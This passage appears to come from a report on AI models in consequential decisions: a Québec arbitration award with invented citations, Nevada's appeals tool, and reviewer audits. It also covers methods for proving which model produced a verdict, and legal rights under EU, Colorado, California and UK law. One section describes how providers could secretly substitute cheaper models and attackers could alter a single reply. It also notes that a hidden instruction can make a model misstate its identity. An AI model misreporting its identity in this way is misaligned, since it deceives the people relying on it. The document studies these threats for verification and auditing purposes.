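Their second argument, that the arbitrator hadn't followed the agreed procedure, succeeded. Santé Québec objected that the law doesn't list the use of AI among the grounds for annulment. The judge agreed, but held that any serious breach of the agreed procedure can be grounds if it undermines the integrity of the process. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision. Writing out reasons is part of deciding, because trying to justify a first impression often shows that it was wrong. An arbitrator must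 also keep deliberations secret, so that the award contains nobody else's opinion.

Santé Québec also argued that the court needed an expert before it could conclude that the arbitrator had used AI. The judge applied the ordinary civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities. Since every legal source the arbitrator cited was false, the judge found it likely that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to review the result. The judge ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

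The judgment is weakest on whether the breach affected the outcome. The judge reasoned that a closer check of the authorities might have changed the arbitrator's mind, and concluded that the breach had probably had an important effect. But by the judge's own account, a real Court of Appeal decision supported the same conclusion as the invented ones, so a careful arbitrator could have dismissed the claim on genuine authority. The argument about procedure is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether the result was wrong.

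The Quebec Superior Court left considerable room for AI. The rule against delegation allows decision-makers to use researchers, clerks, and help with translation and citations, provided that they remain responsible for the writing. An award might survive if its author had used AI minimally or on a less important issue. False references don't automatically invalidate an award, because a court has to weigh how serious the breach was and how it affected the result. The judge also distinguished earlier cases about Chinook, a tool that arranges information for Canadian immigration officers. Federal courts had upheld the officers' decisions in those cases because the evidence showed that the officers, not the software, had made them.

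Parties who use the AAA's system have agreed to an AI draft, so they couldn't object to the draft as such. They could object if the arbitrator signed it without the review promised in the rules, but this would be hard to prove without the draft. Osman and ARIHQ could prove their case only because anyone could look up the false citations. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone would detect excessive reliance on AI when there are no such obvious errors.

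American courts may be less receptive. Federal law lets them overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, told Bloomberg Government that he doubts a hallucinated citation alone would be enough. In an earlier challenge, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the petitioner accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute, but a federal court dismissed the case in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the accusation.

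### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals gives the reviewer the second of the four jobs, in cases where a person's income is at stake. The state began working with Google in September 2023, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reported that the state had a backlog of more than 10,000 appeals, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic. The system receives the transcript of the Zoom hearing and the documents, compares them with the law and relevant past cases, and recommends a decision. An appeals referee checks the decision and signs it. If the referee disagrees, they revise it and the agency investigates the discrepancy.

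The contract required the system to be right nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers. The Nevada Independent reported in March 2026 that, in tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to take in all the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said both faults had been fixed, but that teaching the system to rule accurately was taking much longer than expected. By then the pandemic backlog had subsided. *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, describes the tool as rolled out and says appellants can't opt out.

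The agency expects the tool to produce a ruling in five minutes, but human review adds 10 to 30 minutes. Without AI, a ruling takes between 10 minutes and several hours. The simplest appeals could therefore take longer than before. The tool would save the most time on complicated appeals, but half an hour is also least likely to be enough to check those properly.

At the contract's minimum standard, 100 of every 1,000 recommendations could be wrong. If referees performed like the reviewers in the invented example, they would correct 40 of these but change 27 right ones to wrong, leaving 87 wrong. The referees' real rates could be much better or worse. Nevada has published figures for the tool's speed and target accuracy, but not for how many of its mistakes referees catch.

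Critics mostly expect referees to be too trusting. Fortune (2024) reported worries that people would only glance at cases, and a state senator, Skip Daly, predicted that staff would grow comfortable with the tool. A referee's approval may also make an error harder to undo. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, relays experts' warning that a Nevada district court can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's. If the tool misreads testimony and the referee signs anyway, the mistake may become a finding of fact that the court has to accept.

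Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, also argues that an official who decides a person's case has a duty to think about it and can't leave that to a summary, even if the tool is accurate. His main authority is an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, in which a minister had relied on a summary of people's submissions about land they considered sacred. The judges held that the minister had to know what was in the submissions and form his own view of them. Pasquale accepts that nobody can read every page of a 700-page file, but thinks the official must personally consider the arguments that could decide the case. This is a claim about what the state owes people, so evidence about error rates can't settle it. But like the worry about errors, it supports having the reviewer read more than the model's draft.

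### What could make reviewers better

Reviewers often work under poor conditions that a deployer can change, so these failures don't show that human review is useless. In the invented example, raising the catch rate from 40 to 80 per cent would cut the final error rate from 5.85 to 3.85 per cent. Lowering the rate of wrongful overturning from 3 to 1 per cent would instead cut it to 3.95 per cent, and making both changes would cut it to 1.95 per cent.

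The best-supported change is to give reviewers independent access to the file and to outside sources. In the Québec case, looking up the reference numbers was enough to show that the court decisions were false, and the arbitrator could have done this before signing. Nevada's tool failed to take in some documents, and a referee who read only its draft could not have noticed. For Kota's question about the S&P 500, the search had returned only old forecasts, so a reviewer limited to the same ten sources could not have answered it either. With a table of share prices, the reviewer could have answered in seconds.

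Reviewers can also record their own verdict before they see the model's, which prevents them from simply adopting its answer and makes any disagreement visible. This takes nearly as long as deciding without a model, so a deployer might require it only for large sums or for a random sample of cases.

The evidence that more time helps is less direct. Canadian courts have long held that writing reasons improves decisions, but they base this on experience, not measurement. The researchers who scored AI safety proposals for Baig and colleagues agreed more often after discussing their disagreements in pairs, but some of the increase may come from leaving out the judgements they were less sure of. Extra time also doesn't help a reviewer who has only the draft to read.

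Planted test cases are the most direct way to check whether reviewers are paying attention. The deployer mixes cases with known answers into the normal queue, some with a deliberately wrong verdict, and stops them before they take effect. Nevada's use of old appeals shows that such cases can expose a model's faults, and the agency could test its referees with the same material. Pasquale cites the legal scholar Adam Samaha's doubts about "thoughtfulness audits", including the difficulty of verifying that someone has merely rubber-stamped a decision. Planted cases partly avoid that difficulty, because the deployer only has to count the errors reviewers catch.

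Samaha's other objection, that audits cost money, still applies. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 31 and 50 per cent. If they overturn 9 of 300 correct verdicts, the true rate could be from 1.6 to 5.6 per cent. For a model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, these ranges are too wide to establish whether review does more good than harm. The deployer must also plant correct verdicts as well as errors. Reviewers who expect every odd-looking case to be a planted error may start overturning correct verdicts, which would look like improvement in a test made up only of errors.

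## Proving which model ran and on what input

Anyone who relies on tests, thresholds and reviewers assumes that the requested model produced the answer. The insurer's claims program names a model, sends it the policy and the organiser's documents, and receives "pay". The reply may include the model's name, but the provider's software adds that label, and the insurer can't see what ran on the server. If a different model answered, the error rates the insurer measured beforehand don't apply.

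### Why the wrong model might answer

A provider can cut costs in ways that customers won't notice. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, cutting off part of a long prompt, shortening the model's reasoning or returning a stored answer to a similar request. Another is *quantization*, which stores the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) less precisely. Resellers have the same incentive. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that substitution isn't always dishonest, because an overloaded provider may reroute requests to a less busy version.

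According to *NanoZK* (2026), only contracts deter such substitution today. Another reason to check is that outside evaluators' results may no longer hold if the provider has modified the model since the tests, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a workshop held by the research organisation FAR.AI.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also mentions attackers who tamper with the reply itself. A provider that wants to save money has to substitute a cheaper model on many requests, but a thief with access to the server has to change only one reply, from "refuse" to "pay". Several of the methods below are good at detecting repeated substitution but poor at detecting a single altered reply.

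### Logs and hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The insurer can use this to protect its records:

1. For each claim, it saves the prompt, the evidence, the model's name and settings, and the reply.
2. It hashes this entry together with the previous entry's hash, so that changing an old entry would change every later hash.
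3. Each day it sends the latest hash to someone outside the company or publishes it on a blockchain.

Hashing the insurer's log and keeping a copy of the hash elsewhere adds little overhead and works with any model. The auditor has to trust only that the outside copy is genuine. But a false entry also gets a valid hash, and the insurer can leave entries out. For example, it could run a valid claim five times and log only the refusal. If the model provider numbered and signed every reply, the auditor could detect the missing replies from the gaps in the numbers.

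A signature also prevents the provider from later denying that it sent the reply. But it doesn't establish which model ran, because, as Song notes, the signer is the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

### Running the model again

The most direct check is to send the same prompt to another copy of the model and compare the outputs. Thinking Machines Lab found that rounding and server load can change the output even when everyone is honest, so requiring an exact match won't work. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to services running two small open models and to their own copies, always taking the most probable token, and the outputs never matched exactly.

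TOPLOC, a method from the company Prime Intellect, compares the numbers inside the model instead. It has four steps:

1. As the provider's model writes the reply, the software stores a compact fingerprint of its intermediate values.
2. The provider sends the fingerprint with the reply.
3. A verifier puts the prompt and the finished reply through its own copy of the model. This is quick because all the tokens already exist, so the model can process them together.
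4. The verifier accepts the reply if the two sets of values differ by no more than rounding would explain.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingerprint that takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and reports that it caught every change of model, prompt or precision in tests, with no false alarms. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the fingerprint's use in training a model with 32 billion parameters on strangers' computers, where checking output was up to 100 times faster than generating it. *DiFR* (2025) extends the idea to sampling by also giving the verifier the seed that determined the random choice of words, so the verifier can detect a changed temperature.

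A verifier can save money by checking a random sample. Suppose an auditor reruns 100 of the insurer's 10,000 claims. If the provider used a cheaper model on 20 per cent of all the claims, the chance that the sample includes none of those is about 0.8¹⁰⁰, or practically zero. But if a thief altered a single verdict, the auditor has a 99 per cent chance of missing it.

Rerunning the model requires its weights, the complete prompt and often the random seed. Customers of a closed model don't have the weights, so they would have to rely on an auditor the provider has given access to.

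### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. NVIDIA offers this on its Hopper and Blackwell chips. A verdict with an attestation would work like this:

1. The provider loads the serving software and the weights into the isolated area.
2. The chip hashes what it has loaded and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer.
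3. The caller checks the signature and compares the hash with the published one for the promised software and model.
4. The caller sends the prompt over an encrypted connection that ends inside the isolated area, where the software signs a hash of the prompt and the reply.

Cai and colleagues measured how much running in a protected area slowed a model with 8 billion parameters on one H100 chip. The model produced 3 per cent fewer tokens per second when handling 64 requests at a time, and 15 per cent fewer when handling one. Larger models need several chips to work together in the protected area.

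Hardware attestation adds the least overhead of the methods that can cover a single verdict from a closed model. The caller has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and trust that the chip resists attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing. A hash of secret weights is useful to the insurer only if someone it trusts has confirmed that the hash belongs to the model that evaluators tested. Someone must also decide which environments qualify as trusted. In its work on confidential inference, Anthropic uses a key server to decide this and is exploring whether other parties could run such servers independently.

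### Zero-knowledge proofs

Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. A language model's computation is mostly multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. If a provider claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, a checker can pick a random column of numbers *r* and compare *A* × (*B* × *r*) with *C* × *r*. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong *C* almost always fails it.

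Proof systems for language models use sumcheck, a more elaborate relative of this trick. The provider first publishes a *commitment* to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. After each reply, a program called the prover generates a proof that the committed weights produce that reply from the given prompt. For operations other than addition and multiplication, the proof shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. If it also reveals nothing about them, it is a *zero-knowledge* proof. The verifier has to trust the cryptography, the checking software and that the committed weights are those of the promised model.

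Proofs have become much faster. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues still called them infeasible for large models in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*. Nine months later, Anthropic and its academic partners released FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. The FlashProve figures below come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents a rival system, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measures zkLLM, an influential system from 2024.

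| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds of GPU time for 1,024 tokens | 19 MB | 17 seconds |

Proving speed still depends heavily on software and hardware. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, took 526 seconds on an ordinary processor.

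FlashProve's proofs take 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as normal serving, and Sable's take 41 to 50 times as long as producing the reply. That would be expensive for a chatbot, but a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so proofs for all 10,000 of the insurer's claims would cost about $640 if each claim took that many tokens. The proofs' limited coverage is a greater obstacle than their price.

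Sable and FlashProve both prove computations by an integer version of the model, because normal floating-point arithmetic can give different results from run to run. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most probable token at only 86.3 per cent of positions in one set of texts. Its versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests, so the effect on verdicts may be small. The insurer would still have to measure the integer version's error rates and use that version for its decisions.

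A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choice of words and the point where the model stops. But the proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights but, according to Solberg, its default proof covers only one token, the most probable continuation of a given text. This may be enough for a one-word verdict. But if the model writes its reasons first, a dishonest provider could write those reasons itself and then prove that the model would continue with "pay". An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser standard.

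FlashProve is also a prototype. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of it as "intermediate progress". Its developers have machine-checked proofs that the protocol is sound, but they don't promise that the running code matches the protocol exactly.

Proving only random parts of the computation takes less computation than proving all of it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) did this for some layers of a 70-billion-parameter model, in a single run. Song's FlashProve-Next samples blocks of the computation and works with the model's normal arithmetic. If at least half of the work is bad, each random sample has at most a 1/2 chance of missing it, so the chance that 105 samples all miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times to pass the check with such work would almost certainly fail.

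With these default settings, though, a provider that falsifies just under half of the work or the tokens can pass every time. Song designed them to catch substituted cheaper models, not small changes to the output. Changing "refuse" to "pay" may alter only one token in a 200-token reply, or 0.5 per cent. The method could suit a dispute about whether the customer got the model it paid for, but it doesn't protect a €20,000 verdict from such a change. It is also less developed, and a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

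*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that trades cryptographic certainty for speed. The provider commits to all the model's intermediate values in a tree of hashes, which takes 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, and then reveals the values the verifier asks to check. The guarantee depends on the assumption that different models leave distinguishable traces along the checked path.

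### Comparing two services from outside

An auditor with neither weights nor the provider's cooperation can still compare a service's replies with those of a trusted source. The method in Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) is a statistical test of whether two sets of replies came from the same distribution. One version works as follows:

1. Send the same prompts to both services many times with the same settings.
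2. For pairs of replies, count the positions at which both have the same token. If the models are the same, replies from different services should match about as often as replies from one service.
3. Mix the replies, split them at random into two groups and measure the difference again. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times.
4. Report a mismatch if the real difference is larger than 95 per cent of the random ones.

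This test costs only the price of the queries, but it is easy to defeat. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of a large model's replies with those of a quantized version, the test detected the substitution about 5 per cent of the time, which is also how often it would wrongly flag an honest provider. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style did no better than chance at telling quantized models from the originals. Asking the model what it is doesn't help either, because a hidden instruction can make it give another model's name. A provider could also recognise the auditor's prompts and use the genuine model only for those, so an insurer should test with ordinary past claims instead of well-known benchmarks.

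Newer tests do better. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of what a model knows. Across 16 commercial models, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. With so few honest comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17 per cent. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, targets resellers that send only some requests to a different model. It looks for individual replies that the claimed model would be unlikely to write, because an honest provider's unusual settings tend to shift all replies together. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates the share of requests that a reseller has diverted to another model.

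*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used these tests on unofficial resellers and found that one service's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" both differed statistically from the official versions. It warns that passing doesn't prove a service is honest. The tests also need a genuine reference for comparison, which for a closed model is usually the provider's own service. They can therefore expose a reseller, but not a provider that substitutes another model for all its customers. No test of this kind can establish which model decided a particular claim.

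### Proving where the evidence came from

A proof about the model doesn't show where the documents in the prompt came from, and the insurer needs to know that too. Suppose the organiser submits a copy of the cancellation order from the city's website. The site uses TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, which lets the organiser's browser confirm that it reached the real site. But the TLS connection doesn't prove to the insurer what the site sent, because both ends share the same secret keys and the organiser could use them to forge a page that looks authentic.

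Two research designs solve this without any change to the website. Town Crier (2016) fetches the page inside trusted hardware, which signs it, so the insurer has to trust the chip.

DECO, from 2020, needs no special hardware. The organiser and a verifier set up the connection together, and each holds only part of the key that authenticates the data. The organiser commits to the data it receives before getting the verifier's part of the key, so it cannot forge the data. A zero-knowledge proof can then reveal one fact, such as the time of the order, while keeping the rest of the page private. But the verifier could collude with the organiser, so the insurer must either act as the verifier or trust the party that does.

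Like Oraclize's proofs, both designs prove where a page came from but not whether what it says is true. The organiser could also prove where the city's order came from and leave out the announcement from the evening before.

| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Largest model in the tests above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed log | Nobody changed an entry after its hash left the company | Whether the entry was true and whether any runs are missing | Works with any |
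| Rerunning with a tolerance | The stated model and prompt fit this reply | Cases that nobody reran, and closed models | 32 billion parameters |
| Trusted hardware | The stated software and weights ran on a genuine chip | Flaws in the chip, and which model a secret hash belongs to | 8 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produce the part of the reply that the proof covers | Whether the commitment is to the promised model, and any part not covered | 400 billion |
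| Statistical test | Two services answer differently | Which model decided a particular case | Commercial models of undisclosed size |
| Town Crier or DECO | A named site returned this page | Whether the page is true and what else existed | Not applicable |

### A valid proof of a wrong verdict

In Solberg's notation, a proof establishes that *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*), meaning that the model *F*, with weights *W*, produces the reply *y* from the prompt *x* and the random seed *r*.

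Suppose that, for the concert claim, DECO records authenticate the city's order and the organiser's earlier announcement, and a complete zero-knowledge proof covers the model's reply. The model has overlooked the time on the announcement, and *y* is "pay". The insurer wrongly pays €20,000, even though all the signatures and proofs are valid. Anyone who checks the proof again will get the same result, because the model did produce that answer. The policy appears in the equation only as part of the text in *x*, so the proof does not check *y* against what the policy requires.

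The proof does narrow down the cause by ruling out a substituted model and an altered reply. The remaining possibilities are the model's reading of the case, the wording of the prompt and the evidence. If the insurer had written the rule about the two times as ordinary code, a proof that this code ran correctly would establish more, because anyone could compare the code with the policy.

### What to keep for a later audit

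An auditor who examines the claim two years later will need a *decision record* that contains:

- the exact prompt, including hidden instructions and the version of the criterion then in force
- every document as the model received it, with its source, the time of retrieval and any signed proof of origin
- the search terms, and the results that the caller's software filtered out
- the provider, the exact model version, and settings such as temperature, seed and length limit
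- the full reply from every run, including failed attempts, retries and the votes of other models
- the threshold and the version of the caller's program that turned the verdict into an action
- what any reviewer had on screen, what they changed and when, with the model's original verdict intact
- the attestations or proofs, together with the public keys and software needed to check them.

The record will often contain personal data, so the insurer should publish only its hash. It should also add secret random characters to the record before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone who guessed the contents of a short record could confirm the guess by hashing it.

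Even with a complete record, an auditor can't reproduce the verdict of a closed model that the provider has retired. Its successor may give a different verdict on the same claim, but that wouldn't show whether the old model's verdict was typical of it or a rare accident. The auditor could still check a cryptographic proof made at the time of the decision, because checking it doesn't require the weights.

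But the organiser may want to know whether the verdict would have changed if the letter had been worded differently or the documents had come in another order. A proof covers only the prompt the insurer sent, so answering such questions requires the old model. The insurer can archive an open model's weights and serving software for as long as claims can be disputed. If the model is closed, the insurer has to run these tests before the provider retires it, or persuade the provider to deposit the weights with a third party that can run the tests.

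## What the affected person can demand

A complete decision record is of little use to the affected person unless the law lets them see some of it. Depending on where they live, they may be able to learn that a system influenced the decision, ask why the decision went against them, correct wrong data and have a person review the case. These rights mostly belong to individuals, so suppose the concert organiser is self-employed and the insurer's model has refused the claim.

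### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on a person or affects them about as seriously. A deployer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the deployer relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

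The word "solely" seems to leave a way round the rule. One company could compute a score, another could act on it, and the first could claim that it had decided nothing. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

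The court held that the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the borrower could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not owe one and the bank would not have the information. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the affected person never invokes it.

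Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, considers it less clear that a score is a decision, and notes that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The result therefore depends on evidence of what lenders do, and the ruling might not cover a bank that often lent to people with low scores.

### When the oracle belongs to another company

*Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, interprets the judgment as extending Article 22 to service providers that generate scores. Whether these providers include the company behind a language model depends on how the deployer uses the model.

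A vendor that sells insurers finished verdicts on claims, using its own prompt and choice of evidence, is in a position close to SCHUFA's. If insurers nearly always follow its verdicts, the vendor probably makes the decision under Article 22 and owes the organiser an explanation. But if the insurer writes the prompt, gathers the evidence and calls a general-purpose model, the model's provider normally just processes the data on the insurer's instructions. The insurer then makes the decision and can't refer the organiser to the provider for an explanation.

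The judgment also weakens the defence that a claims handler signed the letter. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities (2018) already required human involvement to be more than a token gesture. Under SCHUFA, a verdict can also count as the decision even when someone else takes the last step. The case concerned two separate organisations, so applying it to a model and a handler in the same company is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

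A high agreement rate, like the one in Utah's prescription pilot, would not show whether reviewers deferred to the model or judged each case themselves. Reviewers' decisions in cases where the model was wrong would be better evidence, so a deployer's records of overturned verdicts could matter in court.

Some people who lose money because of a verdict probably have no rights under Article 22. On Delphi, for example, the model decides whether an event happened and does not assess the people who bet on it.

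### What an explanation has to contain

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. The CJEU explains what that means in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its summary of the judgment in case C-203/22. In that case, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer's credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

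The court requires a description of the "procedure and principles actually applied" that lets the person understand which of their data the company used, and how. It suggests telling the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it.

For the organiser, a sufficient explanation might identify the documents the model received, quote the policy clause in the prompt, and describe how the program turned the verdict into a refusal. It might add that the claim would have succeeded if the announcement had come after the city's order. Neither the model's weights nor a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly would meet the standard, because neither would show how the organiser's documents led to the refusal.

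A company that wants to protect trade secrets has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't make a blanket exception for trade secrets. However, an insurer using a closed model can't disclose what the provider has never told it. It can describe the prompt and the evidence in full, but it knows little about how the model weighed them.

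### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would have helped an insurer that has claims handlers but prefers to use a model.

Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council, moved away from this early in 2026. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) is dated 20 February. *Assessment of the first draft*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the Council's first draft deleted the amendment and left Article 22 unchanged.

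The same draft would have let companies refuse requests for access to personal data if they could demonstrate an "abusive intention". EDRi objects that this could obstruct people trying to find out whether a company used their data lawfully. An organiser who asks for an explanation to prepare a lawsuit might be accused of abusive intention, so the right to an explanation could weaken even if Article 22 does not change.

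The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Members of the Parliament have proposed their own changes, and the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 of their amendments on privacy law in its *Ranking*. On 17 November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned (*Digitaler Omnibus*). The existing Article 22 of the GDPR therefore still applies at the end of 2026, and the final text of the changes is not settled.

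### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that the GDPR may not cover, because it isn't limited to solely automated decisions. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then require the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

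The list includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits or a person's creditworthiness, and systems that help courts or arbitrators apply the law. If Nevada's appeals tool were used in an EU country, a claimant could probably demand an explanation even though a referee signs each ruling. The concert organiser could not, because the only insurance systems on the list are those used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies.

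Parliament approved changes to the Act in June 2026, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports. The changes postponed the duties for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so it will probably have little practical effect before 2 December 2027.

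### Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189

Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024, then repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential public services and benefits.

The act applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision about a person. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. Clerical uses don't count. Unlike Article 22, this test covers a recommendation that a person reads, considers and signs, so nobody has to prove that the reviewer approved it without real scrutiny.

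The deployer's duties follow the course of a decision:

1. Before using the system, the deployer must give clear notice. A prominent public notice or a link near the application form is enough.
2. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to request further details, such as the system's name, version and developer and the sources of the personal data.
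3. On request, it must tell the person how to correct inaccurate personal data. The right does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores.
4. On request, it must also offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The 30-day notice is weaker than the explanation the EU court requires. An employer could truthfully write that it rejected an application and that a model had recommended this, without saying what in the application led to the recommendation. The state's attorney general must issue rules on these notices by 1 January 2027, and those rules may require more.

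The standard for human review is more ambitious. The reviewer needs training, authority to change the decision and enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. They must also consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". This rules out reading only a model's draft, which is one of the main reasons reviewers miss errors. However, the phrase "commercially reasonable" weakens the standard, because a deployer could argue that a review costing $50 is unreasonable for a decision worth $40.

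Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. The affected person can't sue under the act, though they keep any claims they have under other laws. For the financial year to June 2027, the legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the act, based on an estimated need for 0.4 of a full-time post. That is a small budget for the only enforcer, even though the act will apply for only half of that year.

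The act also has wide exemptions. It treats insurers covered by Colorado's existing law on algorithms as compliant in their insurance business, so the concert organiser would probably gain nothing from it. It also exempts most health-care providers from its main duties. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC criticises these exemptions and the removal of the earlier law's duties to assess risks and prevent discrimination.

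Enforcement could start late because the AI company xAI challenged the earlier law in court. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, a court order in the case also covers the replacement law. The order bars the attorney general from pursuing violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or within 14 days after the ruling.

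### General-purpose models under the Colorado act

The Colorado act's definition of automated decision-making technology is broad enough to include a language model. It covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output that helps somebody decide about an individual. The act does not use the term "general-purpose model", and it mentions foundation models and large language models only to exclude spreadsheets that use them from an exemption.

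Technology that communicates with consumers in ordinary language, which would include most chatbots, is exempt only if nobody has configured or intended it for these decisions and a usage policy prohibits them. A landlord's program that sends rental applications to a model and acts on the output would not qualify, because the landlord has configured it for such decisions.

The landlord would therefore owe applicants notice, a description of the decision and possibly a review. The developer's duties are less certain, because a developer must document the system's limitations and training data only if somebody marketed, configured, contracted or licensed the system for this kind of decision. A company is not a developer if its component ends up in such a system without its actual knowledge, or if it builds a system purely for internal use.

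If the landlord writes the program and the provider knows nothing about it, neither seems to be a developer, so no one would have to write the documentation. The act requires deployers to pass on some details only as far as a developer has supplied them. An applicant could then learn that a model had influenced the decision but little about the model's known weaknesses. A provider that sells a tenant-screening product would have to supply that information.

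Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties, so someone always has them. But that company still can't describe training data it has never seen.

### California and the United Kingdom

Businesses must comply with the California privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. The rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person can interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. People can ask how the system worked in their case, and can often opt out unless the business offers an appeal to a human. The final rules omit insurance from their list of significant decisions.

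The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the version of Article 22 that the UK had inherited from the EU. Companies may now make most automated decisions on the ordinary legal grounds for using data, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must still inform people and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement".

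| Law | What triggers it | What the person can learn | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
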